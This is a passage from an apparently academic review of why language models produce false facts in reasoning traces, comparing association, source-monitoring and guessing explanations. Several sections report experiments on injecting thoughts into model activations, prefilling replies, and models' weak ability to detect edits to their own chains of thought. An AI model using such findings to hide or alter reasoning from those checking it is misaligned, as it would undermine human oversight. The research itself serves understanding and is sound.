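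The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those that the model answered correctly after every trace or after none. They plotted each remaining question on a graph, with its success rate after clean traces on the horizontal axis and its rate after hallucinated traces on the vertical one. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If a line with a slope of 0.84 passes through zero, a model that answers a question correctly after 50% of clean traces would do so after about 42% of hallucinated ones.

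This comparison controls for question difficulty and suggests that difficulty explains much of the original gap. In the pooled figures, hallucinated traces succeeded 0.64 times as often as clean ones on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.45 times as often on EntityQuestions.

The comparison does not show that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a single mix-up, such as confusing two novels with similar titles, could produce both. Chance could also explain part of the shortfall in the slopes. A success rate based on ten or twenty traces is imprecise, and random error in the horizontal values tends to flatten a fitted line even where there is no effect. The comparison also does not show where the false facts came from, since a guess in the middle of a trace could do as much damage as an association.

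Choosing traces by their facts improves accuracy a little. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this with existing traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when they kept only traces that stated some facts, and to 31.3% when they kept only those whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. The same doubt about cause applies here, because they selected traces but didn't change them.

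### Words that pull a model toward a false answer

A firmer test is to change the text before a question and see whether the answer changes. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) added true sentences to simple prompts. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it answers "Chicago" when the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". They then took 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer, and placed a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before them, repeated up to five times. The more times they repeated the sentence, the more often the false answer became more likely than the true one.

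Perhaps the models only repeated a word they had just read. *When Context Misleads* (2026) cites evidence that language models give a higher probability to words already in the prompt, relevant or not, even when this makes the continuation false. But simple repetition does not explain why Jiang and colleagues could also change answers with words merely close in meaning to the false one, such as "France" for "French". Their models were small and are now old. The Chicago sentence changed LLaMA-7B's answer in an example that repeats the sentence eight times, and a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions was somewhat sensitive to the word "not".

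An association can even cross from one person to another. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced what 13 models wrote next. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether the detail has to be about the person in question. It compared prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is" with "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and the mention of koalas influenced the answer in both. Henry and Michael are imaginary, so these answers can't be checked and are not false facts. But a trace often discusses several people, and if the same thing happens there, the model could attribute one person's details to another.

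Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain such errors in general and offer a way to trace them. In one example, a model must complete a text about a successful singer who was born in New York, never watched *The Lion King*, and has a name beginning with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model writes "Elton John", who was not born in New York and composed songs for the film. A few pieces of the text ("Lion", "King", "El") triggered this answer, while "born in New York" had too little effect.

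They call such a set of pieces a subsequence. The pieces must keep their order but need not be next to each other. The strength of the association between a subsequence $\tilde{s}$ of the prompt and a piece of output $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in the output} \mid \tilde{s} \text{ in the prompt})}{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in the output})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model names Elton John in 2% of all its answers but in 10% of answers to prompts that contain the subsequence "Lion King". The subsequence makes the name five times as likely, so $\Psi = \ln 5 = 1.61$. If the subsequence made no difference, $\Psi$ would be zero.

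If the subsequences act independently, their effects add up:

$$\log P(\tilde{o} \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(\tilde{o}) + \sum_{\tilde{s}} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s})$$

If "successful singer" also makes the name four times as likely, the probability becomes 2% × 5 × 4, or 40%. When two answers are about equally common overall, the one with the larger sum is the more probable output, whether or not it is true. The equation closely resembles the one in ACT-R, which also has a starting level for each answer and a contribution from every cue. Sun and colleagues' equation is only an approximation, because real subsequences overlap ("King" is part of "Lion King") and so are not independent. They present this part of their argument as an intuition, not a proof.

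To find the trigger behind a given error, they make several hundred variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They run the model on each variant and calculate how strongly each token is associated with the false answer. They keep the 20 tokens with the strongest association, try adding one more token to each, keep the 20 best combinations, and repeat.

The researchers then tested each trigger in new prompts that were otherwise random or that other models had written, and counted how often the same false answer came back. Triggers half as long as the original prompt brought it back 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% in the smaller Olmo-7B. The best results from older methods of finding important words were 19.8% and 27.5%.

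In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave it only the web link. GPT-4o instead described a well-known paper about a training method called Adam. It still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept a few pieces of the link and surrounded them with random tokens or with a story about a cat jumping over the moon.

These associations plausibly come from the training text. Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could calculate, for each trigger, what share of the documents containing it also contained the false answer. That share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger brought the answer back. The measure resembles backward associative strength in that researchers estimate the link separately from the error it is meant to explain. However, the correlation pools very different tasks, from naming software packages to writing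 biographies, and some of it may reflect differences between tasks.

The account also allows for errors that are not intrusions. When neither the right answer nor the false one is strongly linked to the prompt, Sun and colleagues attribute the result to random sampling, which amounts to a guess. Anyone who calls a particular false fact an intrusion therefore has to show that it was strongly linked to the prompt.

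### Common facts that displace rare ones

How often a fact appears in training affects how easily it displaces others. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Olmo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The answer fit "AI scientists" but not "female", an error the researchers call knowledge overshadowing. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes it as a model giving a common fact in answer to a question about a rarer one that shares the same background.

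Rare facts might simply be harder to learn, so Zhang and colleagues built training sets of invented facts, such as where an event took place, and controlled the ratio of common facts to rare ones. They asked about the rare facts and counted how often the model gave the common answer. Llama-2-7B's error rate on location questions was 51.2% at a ratio of 10 to 1, 59.4% at 25 to 1, 67.8% at 50 to 1 and 74.4% at 100 to 1.

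Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into a formula. They trained models from scratch on artificial data and changed one factor at a time. The error measure $R$ is the probability of the common answer after a question about the rare fact, divided by its probability after a question about the common one. The results followed three similar equations:

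$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

- $P$ is relative popularity, the number of training examples of the common fact for each example of the rare one.
- $L$ is relative length, the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the part that identifies the rare fact.
- $S$ is the size of the model.
- The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

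Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a factor adds about the same amount to the error rate. The earlier figures for Llama-2-7B roughly fit this pattern. Raising the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 added 8.4 percentage points, and raising it from 50:1 to 100:1 added 6.6.

Relative length is the least obvious of the three factors. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" separates the topic from the far more common one of North Korea's leader. The researchers count this as one token out of seven, so $L$ is 7. The model in their example answered "Kim Jong Un". They also asked GPT-4o for the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it. It correctly answered 0% when the question was short, but 50% when they described the thought experiment at greater length, even though the description still said that the cat was dead.

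The first two factors fit the activation view well. In ACT-R, a common fact has a higher base-level activation, and in a longer prompt the one useful word gets a smaller share of attention. Model size fits less well, because spreading activation does not imply that a larger memory should make more such errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of size to generalisation, because larger models pick up common patterns more readily and apply them too widely.

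The formula predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on more natural text with an average relative error of 8.0%. It cannot hold indefinitely, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Some models in the 2024 experiments reached 100% on artificial data at a ratio of 100 to 1. The models had at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody can yet say exactly how much more common one fact is than another in real training text.

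None of these experiments used reasoning traces, where relative length could matter a great deal. In the question "Where was Obama born?", only the word "born" points to Honolulu rather than Chicago. After a page about his career, that word is a much smaller part of the model's context. If the law also applies to traces, a long digression should make overshadowing more likely, and repeating the question should make it less likely.

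### Interference between stored patterns

Research on associative-memory networks provides a mathematical model of how true memories can combine into a false one. These networks store patterns, such as images, and recover them from damaged or partial copies. Each possible state of a network has an energy, and every stored pattern should be at a low point. The network starts from the damaged or partial copy and moves to states of lower energy until it can go no lower.

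John Hopfield's 1982 network can store about 0.15 random patterns per neuron. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains that as the number of patterns approaches this limit, they interfere with each other and create extra low points in the network's energy, called spurious states. Many of these are mixtures of a few stored patterns, and the network settles into them just as it would into a true memory. Similar patterns interfere more.

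Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, describe a network in which two stored patterns are enough to produce a false one. Its energy falls as this score rises:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{\mu} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \xi_\mu \rVert^2}{r^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $\xi_\mu$ is a stored pattern, and $r$ is the distance over which a pattern has any effect. For a simple case, take two patterns at 0 and 1 on a line, with $r = 0.8$:

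| State | From the pattern at 0 | From the pattern at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score has a peak at 0.5, where no pattern was stored, and in this case that peak is higher than the peaks at the true patterns. A network that starts at 0.1 moves to the true pattern at 0, but one that starts at 0.3 moves to the false pattern at 0.5. Both true patterns are still in memory, and the starting point determines which one the network finds, or whether it finds either. Hoover and colleagues compare this with a language model that states a false fact even though it can produce the correct one in other settings.

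The comparison is suggestive but depends on the choice of network. In the more usual design, whose update rule matches the attention step in a transformer, a blend forms only when stored patterns merge, and the network can then no longer recall them separately. A model that writes "Chicago" in one trace and "Honolulu" in the next can clearly still recall both. *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* argues that blends of the classic kind are largely a product of simplified neurons that can only be on or off. A blend is also an average of stored patterns, whereas "Obama was born in Chicago" joins a real person to a real city through the wrong relation.

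Better evidence of interference comes from language models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that teaching a model new facts makes it forget some old ones. In one test, a small Qwen model answered 93% of familiar questions correctly early in fine-tuning, but only 78% after it had learned thousands of unrelated new facts.

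Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The amount of forgetting depended on how much the model's internal representations of the new names overlapped with those of existing names. If the model had run out of room to store facts, or had learned to give an answer whether or not it knew one, the random codes should have caused forgetting too.

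This supports the activation view's assumption that models store similar facts in overlapping form. It does not show that the process occurs in a trace, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and writing a trace does not. It is also unclear which kind of similarity matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, and less to those with related meaning. Some intrusions may therefore come from words that often occur together rather than from related ideas.

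### What the activation view predicts

If activation causes the false facts in traces, they should be strongly associated with the text just before them. "Chicago" should be more strongly linked to the preceding sentences than "Honolulu" is, and also more strongly than other plausible cities such as Boston, because a sensible guess would be on topic too. Researchers would need to measure these links separately, from training text or other prompts, because otherwise they could call any error an association after the fact. Psychologists likewise measure backward associative strength before anyone studies a list.

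False facts should also become more common as related statements accumulate. Each extra sentence about Obama's career in Chicago should make the city a little more likely to appear as his birthplace, much as extra sentences about Guam did in the Eiffel Tower prompts. Sentences about his childhood in Hawaii should have the opposite effect. A fair test would compare the error rate per statement in traces of equal length that differ in what their statements are associated with. Counting errors in long and short traces would not test this, because a long trace has more places for an error to occur.

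Removing the related statements should make the false fact less common. Researchers could replace the sentences about Chicago in a trace with filler of the same length and let the model continue. Some errors would probably remain, since Obama's name in the question is itself a cue for Chicago. But if "Chicago" appeared just as often without those sentences, they did not cause it. Cutting every related sentence, including the ones about Hawaii, should lead the model to produce fewer false neighbours, but also to miss some right answers that priming had helped it recall.

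## The second view: the model loses track of where a statement came from

On the monitoring view, wrong associations are a normal part of reasoning, and a false fact appears when the model treats one of them as established. "Chicago" is a reasonable candidate for Obama's birthplace, and it does little harm if the model suggests it, questions it and then settles on "Honolulu". The error occurs if the model writes "maybe Chicago" and then, twenty lines later, "since he was born in Chicago", with no new evidence in between.

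The best argument for this view is that a model writes its guesses and its knowledge in the same kind of text and uses both as context for later steps, so it can easily come to treat a guess as a fact. Without a word like "maybe", the sentence "Obama was born in Chicago" looks the same whether the model recalled it or made it up. The view would also explain why models fail to reject false facts that they could correct. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* found that models usually got the fact right when asked about it separately, so ignorance was not the main problem.

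*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A doctoral student used a tool that shows which steps of a trace depend on which to examine a model's reasoning about a question that required several facts. The model first stated a piece of information tentatively, then restated it as definite and based later steps on it without finding anything to confirm it. This is one person's reading of one trace, so it shows what the error looks like but not how common it is.

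### Three sources a model could confuse

A statement in a trace can come from the prompt, from the model's own earlier text or from its weights. A model could mistake one source for another in several ways:

| Real source | Mistaken for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier text | The prompt | "The question says that he was born in Chicago", when only the model said so |
| Its own earlier text | Its weights | "He is known to have been born in Chicago", after the model guessed it |
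| Its weights | The prompt | A summary of a document that repeats what the model learned in training instead of what the document says |

People have to infer a source from the memory itself, whereas a model's context still contains the earlier text. Special markers also separate the user's words from the model's, so a model should be able to avoid mistaking its own text for the prompt. Mistaking a guess for knowledge is harder to avoid, because the position of a sentence shows that the model wrote it but not whether the model was recalling or guessing. Any record of that would have to be in the model's internal states. A transformer keeps part of these states by storing vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, which attention reads at later steps.

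### Telling given words from generated ones

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a human experiment to test whether models can distinguish their own words from a user's. They took related word pairs from 36 DRM lists. In some trials the model received both words and had to repeat the second. In others it received only the first and had to supply a second. It then had to classify the second word as external or its own and report how confident it was. The six models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two larger Llama models from Meta.

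When the question came straight after the word, every model identified all of its own words correctly. This was an easy test because the word was so recent. Accuracy on given words ranged from 47.9% to 100%, depending on the model and the format. Many of the errors came after the model failed to copy the given word and wrote a different one, so the question about its source had no clear answer.

The researchers then added a delay by having a model work through 10 or 20 pairs before it answered questions about where the words had come from. Without feedback, the models were now right about 76.34% of the given words but only 38.46% of their own.

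Much of this reversal may come from a preference for answering "external". The models gave that answer for 76% of the given words, but also for about 62% of their own, so the source of a word changed the rate by only 15 percentage points. One Gemma model was wrong about all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well a judge separates two categories regardless of which answer it prefers. A value of zero means no ability to separate them. Most models scored close to zero without feedback, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored about 2.0 after the shorter lists and 1.6 after the longer ones.

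When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, average accuracy became almost equal for the two sources, at about 57%. The effect varied widely between models. The basic 12-billion-parameter Gemma began to swap the two answers, which means that it could tell the two kinds of word apart but mislabelled them. Confidence did not predict accuracy in the delayed test either.

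These results partly support the monitoring view, because most of the models did lose track of who had supplied a word. People also tend to credit their own words to an outside source in tasks like this. But the resemblance may be superficial, because people make more of these mistakes when the words are closely related, while relatedness had hardly any effect on the models' accuracy.

The delay is also different for a model, because the earlier words normally remain available in its context. Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on context length at the software's default. If any of the longer sessions exceeded that limit, the early pairs would have dropped out of the model's input. The task also tests only whether the model can identify who supplied a word, so a model could do it perfectly and still fail to recognize that a claim in its trace began as a guess.

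### Errors in a model's own text

A model that monitors sources badly might also check its own statements less carefully than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error that comes from an outside source but leave the same error alone in their own output. The paper calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it by how far correction falls when the error is the model's own. The drop was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), summarising the earlier results, reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

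This comparison changes only the source of the error and keeps its content the same, as a test of the monitoring view should. However, "Wait" contains no information about sources. If it restores most of the correction, the models could probably already find the error but had not begun to check. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes this to training text with few examples of writers correcting themselves. Models used words that signal a correction 179.5% more often on one set of mathematics problems, and 73.6% more often on another, when the error came from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* instead attributes the blind spot to how an error spreads through attention from one step to the next. Neither explanation requires the model to confuse one source with another.

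In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested source judgements inside reasoning traces. They altered half of the traces from four open reasoning models, for example by inserting a step, deleting the second half or substituting another model's trace for the same problem. They warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the chance level of 50%, even when half the trace was missing. Without the warning, it was no better than chance.

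The models also did no better with their own traces than with those of other models, so they did not seem to be recognising their own way of reasoning. They mainly detected steps that looked out of place. When asked to locate an irrelevant step that the researchers had inserted, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. For a deleted or reworded step, the rate was in the low single digits. In another test, where the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the reasoning, the models' accuracy at detecting a change fell well below chance.

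That last result is the most relevant to false facts, which are usually on topic too. If these models can fail to detect a sentence they didn't write because it fits the subject, they are unlikely to detect that "Obama was born in Chicago" is out of place in a trace about his career. But Napa and colleagues could test only models that let users edit their traces, which excluded the strongest commercial ones.

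Models therefore treat their own errors differently from errors that come from elsewhere, yet cannot reliably distinguish their own traces from others. Both findings make sense if a model's treatment of text depends on where the text appears. The blind-spot tests present the outside error as the words of a user or a tool, whereas everything in a trace appears as the model's own words, including text that somebody else put there.

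### How a model can recognise words it did not choose

Some models can check whether they meant to write something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this with prefilling, in which a user or researcher writes part of the model's reply. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said that it was an accident.

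Lindsey then repeated the test, this time changing the model's internal states. Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. Adding this pattern while the model read the original sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply, made the model much more likely to say that it had meant the word. It sometimes also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

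In one control, adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model had not simply become more agreeable. In another, adding the pattern for bread after the word had already appeared did not have the effect either. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal states from before the word, which seem to hold something like a plan for what to say. This resembles human source monitoring, which can also go wrong when features are misleading.

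Models can also keep such a pattern separate from what they read. Lindsey added the pattern for a word while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking of or to copy the sentence. All the Claude models did both more often than chance. These abilities are unreliable, however. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a thought might have been injected and asked about it directly, the model detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings.

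This kind of check would probably not catch a false fact that the model wrote itself. "Bread" is suspicious because nothing in the model's earlier states pointed to it. When the model itself writes "Chicago", its earlier states did point to Chicago, so the word matches what the model planned to write. The monitoring view requires a check that can tell guesses from knowledge, and this one only detects whether the words are the model's own.

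G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models also respond to their own text without anyone asking them about it. They measured entropy, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Five models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with size. It was also absent in a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

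Part of the explanation is surprise, which is high when a token had a low probability. A model's own words rarely surprise it. The researchers added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy changed roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

- $H$ is the entropy before the new token, and $\Delta H$ is the change after it.
- $S$ is the surprise of the new token, $-\ln p$.
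- $a$ is how strongly the entropy responds to surprise.
- $\beta$ is the change that occurs when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

$\beta$ was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative at the start of a model's reply to a user. If $\beta$ were −0.3 (an invented value), a token of average surprise would reduce an entropy of 1 to 0.7. A model that has begun to answer therefore tends to become more certain as it continues, even when nothing in its text justifies this.

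That could lead the model to treat a guess as a fact, since each sentence after "Chicago" would make alternatives less likely. But this is speculation, because G. and Lindsey did not test false facts. Entropy measures certainty about the next token, and a model can be certain how a sentence will continue without representing whether it is true.

They also tested whether a model reports a prefilled reply. They gave Llama 3.1 70B an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and prefilled the start of its reply with "Haggis is". The model correctly reported the prefill with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, depending on the subject. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's words with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the other.

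The replacement worked even when they made it after the reply had ended, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare its plan with its text only when it needs to report on them. They also split the effect of the replacement into two parts and found that the part involving the model's representation of surprise did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. The automatic response to a model's own text and the explicit report must therefore depend on different mechanisms.

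This distinction matters for traces because a model may be able to check a statement's source but not do so. The models in the study by Napa and colleagues did no better than chance without a warning. This is consistent with that possibility, although a warning helped them only slightly. An ordinary trace contains no request to check where its statements came from.

A model may also notice that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test for injected thoughts with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen noticed an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers but correctly named the concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly sensed the concept, its wrong guesses should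 have been related to it.

Further tests separated noticing the injection from naming the concept. When the researchers had the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points in Qwen, but noticing rose by only 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model noticed it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones.

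Some of Qwen's reports of noticing an injected thought probably came from a tendency to say yes. Under strong injection at one layer, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for real detection on the layers where Qwen said yes clearly more often about itself than about another model.

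If models detect anomalies in this way during ordinary reasoning, a model might detect that something in its trace is wrong without identifying Chicago as the error. It could then withdraw a true statement and keep the false one. Nobody has shown that false facts trigger this kind of detection, and they are less abnormal than an artificial change to a model's activations.

### Reading from a document or recalling from memory

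A model can also confuse information from its training with information from its prompt. If a user supplies a document that the model saw in training, the model may answer from the document or from memory, and the wording may be the same either way. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for the difference in the model's internal states. They call their method computational reality monitoring, after reality monitoring in humans.

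The model runs twice, once with the document and once without it. At each of several layers, the researchers take the internal state at the last token from both runs, subtract one from the other, and measure how far the difference extends in a chosen direction:

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\ v_\ell \rangle$$

- $h_\ell^{c}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ with the document, and $h_\ell^{0}$ is the state without it.
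- $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across a set of examples.
- The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results.

For example, take a state with two numbers, though real states contain thousands. If the state is (1, 2) without the document and (2, 4) with it, the difference is (1, 2). If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A simple classifier then uses the results from all the chosen layers to predict whether the document was in the model's training text.

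Across nine models, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigns to the document scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Adding measures of the output to the internal measures barely improved performance, which suggests that the difference is hardly visible in what the model writes.

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the method does not show which source a model used for a particular answer. A model may read a familiar document carefully, or fill in an unfamiliar one from memory of something similar. In the main test, the familiar passages dated from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018, so some of the difference may come from the age of the text. The classifier still worked when the researchers matched passages by topic, but it performed at chance on another benchmark, MIMIR, which they attribute to the way MIMIR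 divides its documents.

For traces without documents, this work is mostly useful as a method. Researchers could run a model with and without one of its own earlier sentences and compare its states in the same way. That might show how much a later claim depends on the sentence, but the classifier would need examples in which the true source is known.

### False facts that training reinforces

A model can also retain a false fact after the trace in which it appeared. Atmakuru and Goyal used reinforcement learning to train six open models to answer questions. In this method, a model writes several traces and answers for each question, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. They wanted to know whether the models would learn the false statements in traces that led to correct answers.

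Such statements were common in both question sets. False facts appeared in 27% to 46% of sentences on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and in 44% to 55% on QuALITY, which asks about stories the models had studied and had to recall from memory.

For each false fact $h$, they measured how much better the model recalled it after training on the trace:

$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ after the update} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before it}$$

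Recall here means choosing the false fact in a multiple-choice question. For example, if a trace placed Mount Everest in Arizona, the question would be where Everest is, with Arizona among the options. Recall rose by an average of 4.83 points for false facts in rewarded traces, and by 0.17 points for false facts in unrewarded traces, which the models produced on questions outside the training set.

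Retracting a false fact made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the rise for false facts that the model retracted in the same trace was within 0.18 points of the rise for those it didn't retract in every model, with an average difference of 0.08. When "None of the above" was an option, the models also became less likely to choose it, by 7.23 points on average.

A model that picks a falsehood in a multiple-choice question might not state it unprompted. Most of the questions also lacked the true answer, because the other options only had to be plausible. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 included it. On those, the models chose the true answer 27 times at first and 15 times after one pass through the training questions, while their choices of the false fact rose from 8 to 14. The probability the models assigned to the false statements also rose sharply right after the update.

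One could interpret this as a loss of source information, in which the model retains "Everest is in Arizona" but loses the fact that it was a passing suggestion, much as a person may remember a claim and forget that somebody refuted it. This is only an analogy, and Atmakuru and Goyal give a simpler explanation. The reward depends on the final answer but applies to the whole trace. If the answer is right, training makes every sentence before it more likely, including the false one and its retraction. Training includes no step that checks where a statement came from, so the error is not a failure of such a check.

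The pattern of results favours the simpler explanation. False facts that earned no reward hardly became easier to recall, although the models had written those too. The effect was also stronger for harder questions, which the training method can explain. It compares each reward with the others for the same question:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one trace, and $A$ determines how strongly training reinforces that trace. Suppose a model produces eight traces, and each gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If six are right, each of those six gets an $A$ of 0.58. If only one is right, it gets 2.65. Training therefore reinforces false facts much more strongly when they appear in the only trace that answers a hard question correctly. A failure of source monitoring would not obviously produce this difference.

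The finding still makes it harder to classify false facts by their origin. Suppose a model guesses during training that Everest is in Arizona, and the guess becomes part of its weights. If the statement appears in a later trace, the model is in a sense recalling it correctly, and no test of that trace alone could show that it began as a guess.

### What should follow if monitoring fails

If models lose track of sources, they should reuse false facts as premises. After writing "maybe Chicago", a model should treat Chicago as settled in later steps almost as often as if it had left out the "maybe". The false fact should also affect conclusions that depend on it, such as which state issued Obama's birth certificate. Simple activation would make the word "Chicago" more likely to appear again, but would not by itself lead the model to reason from the false fact.

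Models reason from false statements that other people supply. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions in science and programming, adding either a true passage or one that contained a false statement. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower on average with the false passages, and 16.9 points lower for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was rare for a model to both identify the error and reach the right answer. However, a model has some reason to trust what a user says, so these results do not show what it does with its own guesses.

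A closer test would insert the false statement into the trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) does this for mathematics, using an invented theorem that begins with words like "I remember that". Changing the opening to "I am only guessing that" would alter only the apparent source of the false content. If the monitoring view is right, a model that uses the label should rely less on the guess than on the memory. The two versions should do similar damage if the activation view is right, because both contain the same associated words.

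Labels should help for the same reason. A model could label each statement in its trace as given in the question, recalled or guessed, and repeat the label whenever it reused the statement. This would work only if the model could distinguish recall from guessing when it first wrote the statement. Otherwise labelling could backfire, as Hicks and Marsh's source question did with people, because the model could label a guess as a memory and then rely on it more. Researchers could avoid that problem by adding correct labels themselves.

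Warnings should also reduce false facts, especially if they come before the model starts to reason, as they do for people in the DRM task. The effect of "Wait" on mathematical errors gives some reason to expect this. But a warning could also make a model more hesitant about everything it writes, so researchers would have to count the true facts that disappear along with the false ones. They should also check where in the trace the improvement occurs. Better monitoring should mainly stop a model from building on its earlier guesses, and should do much less to keep "Chicago" from coming up.

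## The third view: false facts are guesses or failures to select a stored answer

If a model never learned where Obama was born, its training rewards guessing a city over answering "I don't know." Even if it did learn the birthplace, it may give another city a slightly higher score when it writes the answer. This third explanation needs no theory of human memory, because neither case requires earlier sentences to activate "Chicago" or the model to forget where a statement came from.

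Guesses and failures to select a stored answer need separate evidence. More training text about Obama would help a model that lacks the fact, but a model that already stores it needs a better way to retrieve it. The main argument for both explanations is simplicity. If the rarity of a fact and how readily a model answers already predict where errors occur, activation and monitoring are hardly needed to explain them.

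### Facts that the model never learned well

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text will make such errors even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to sort come from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates then obey

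$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
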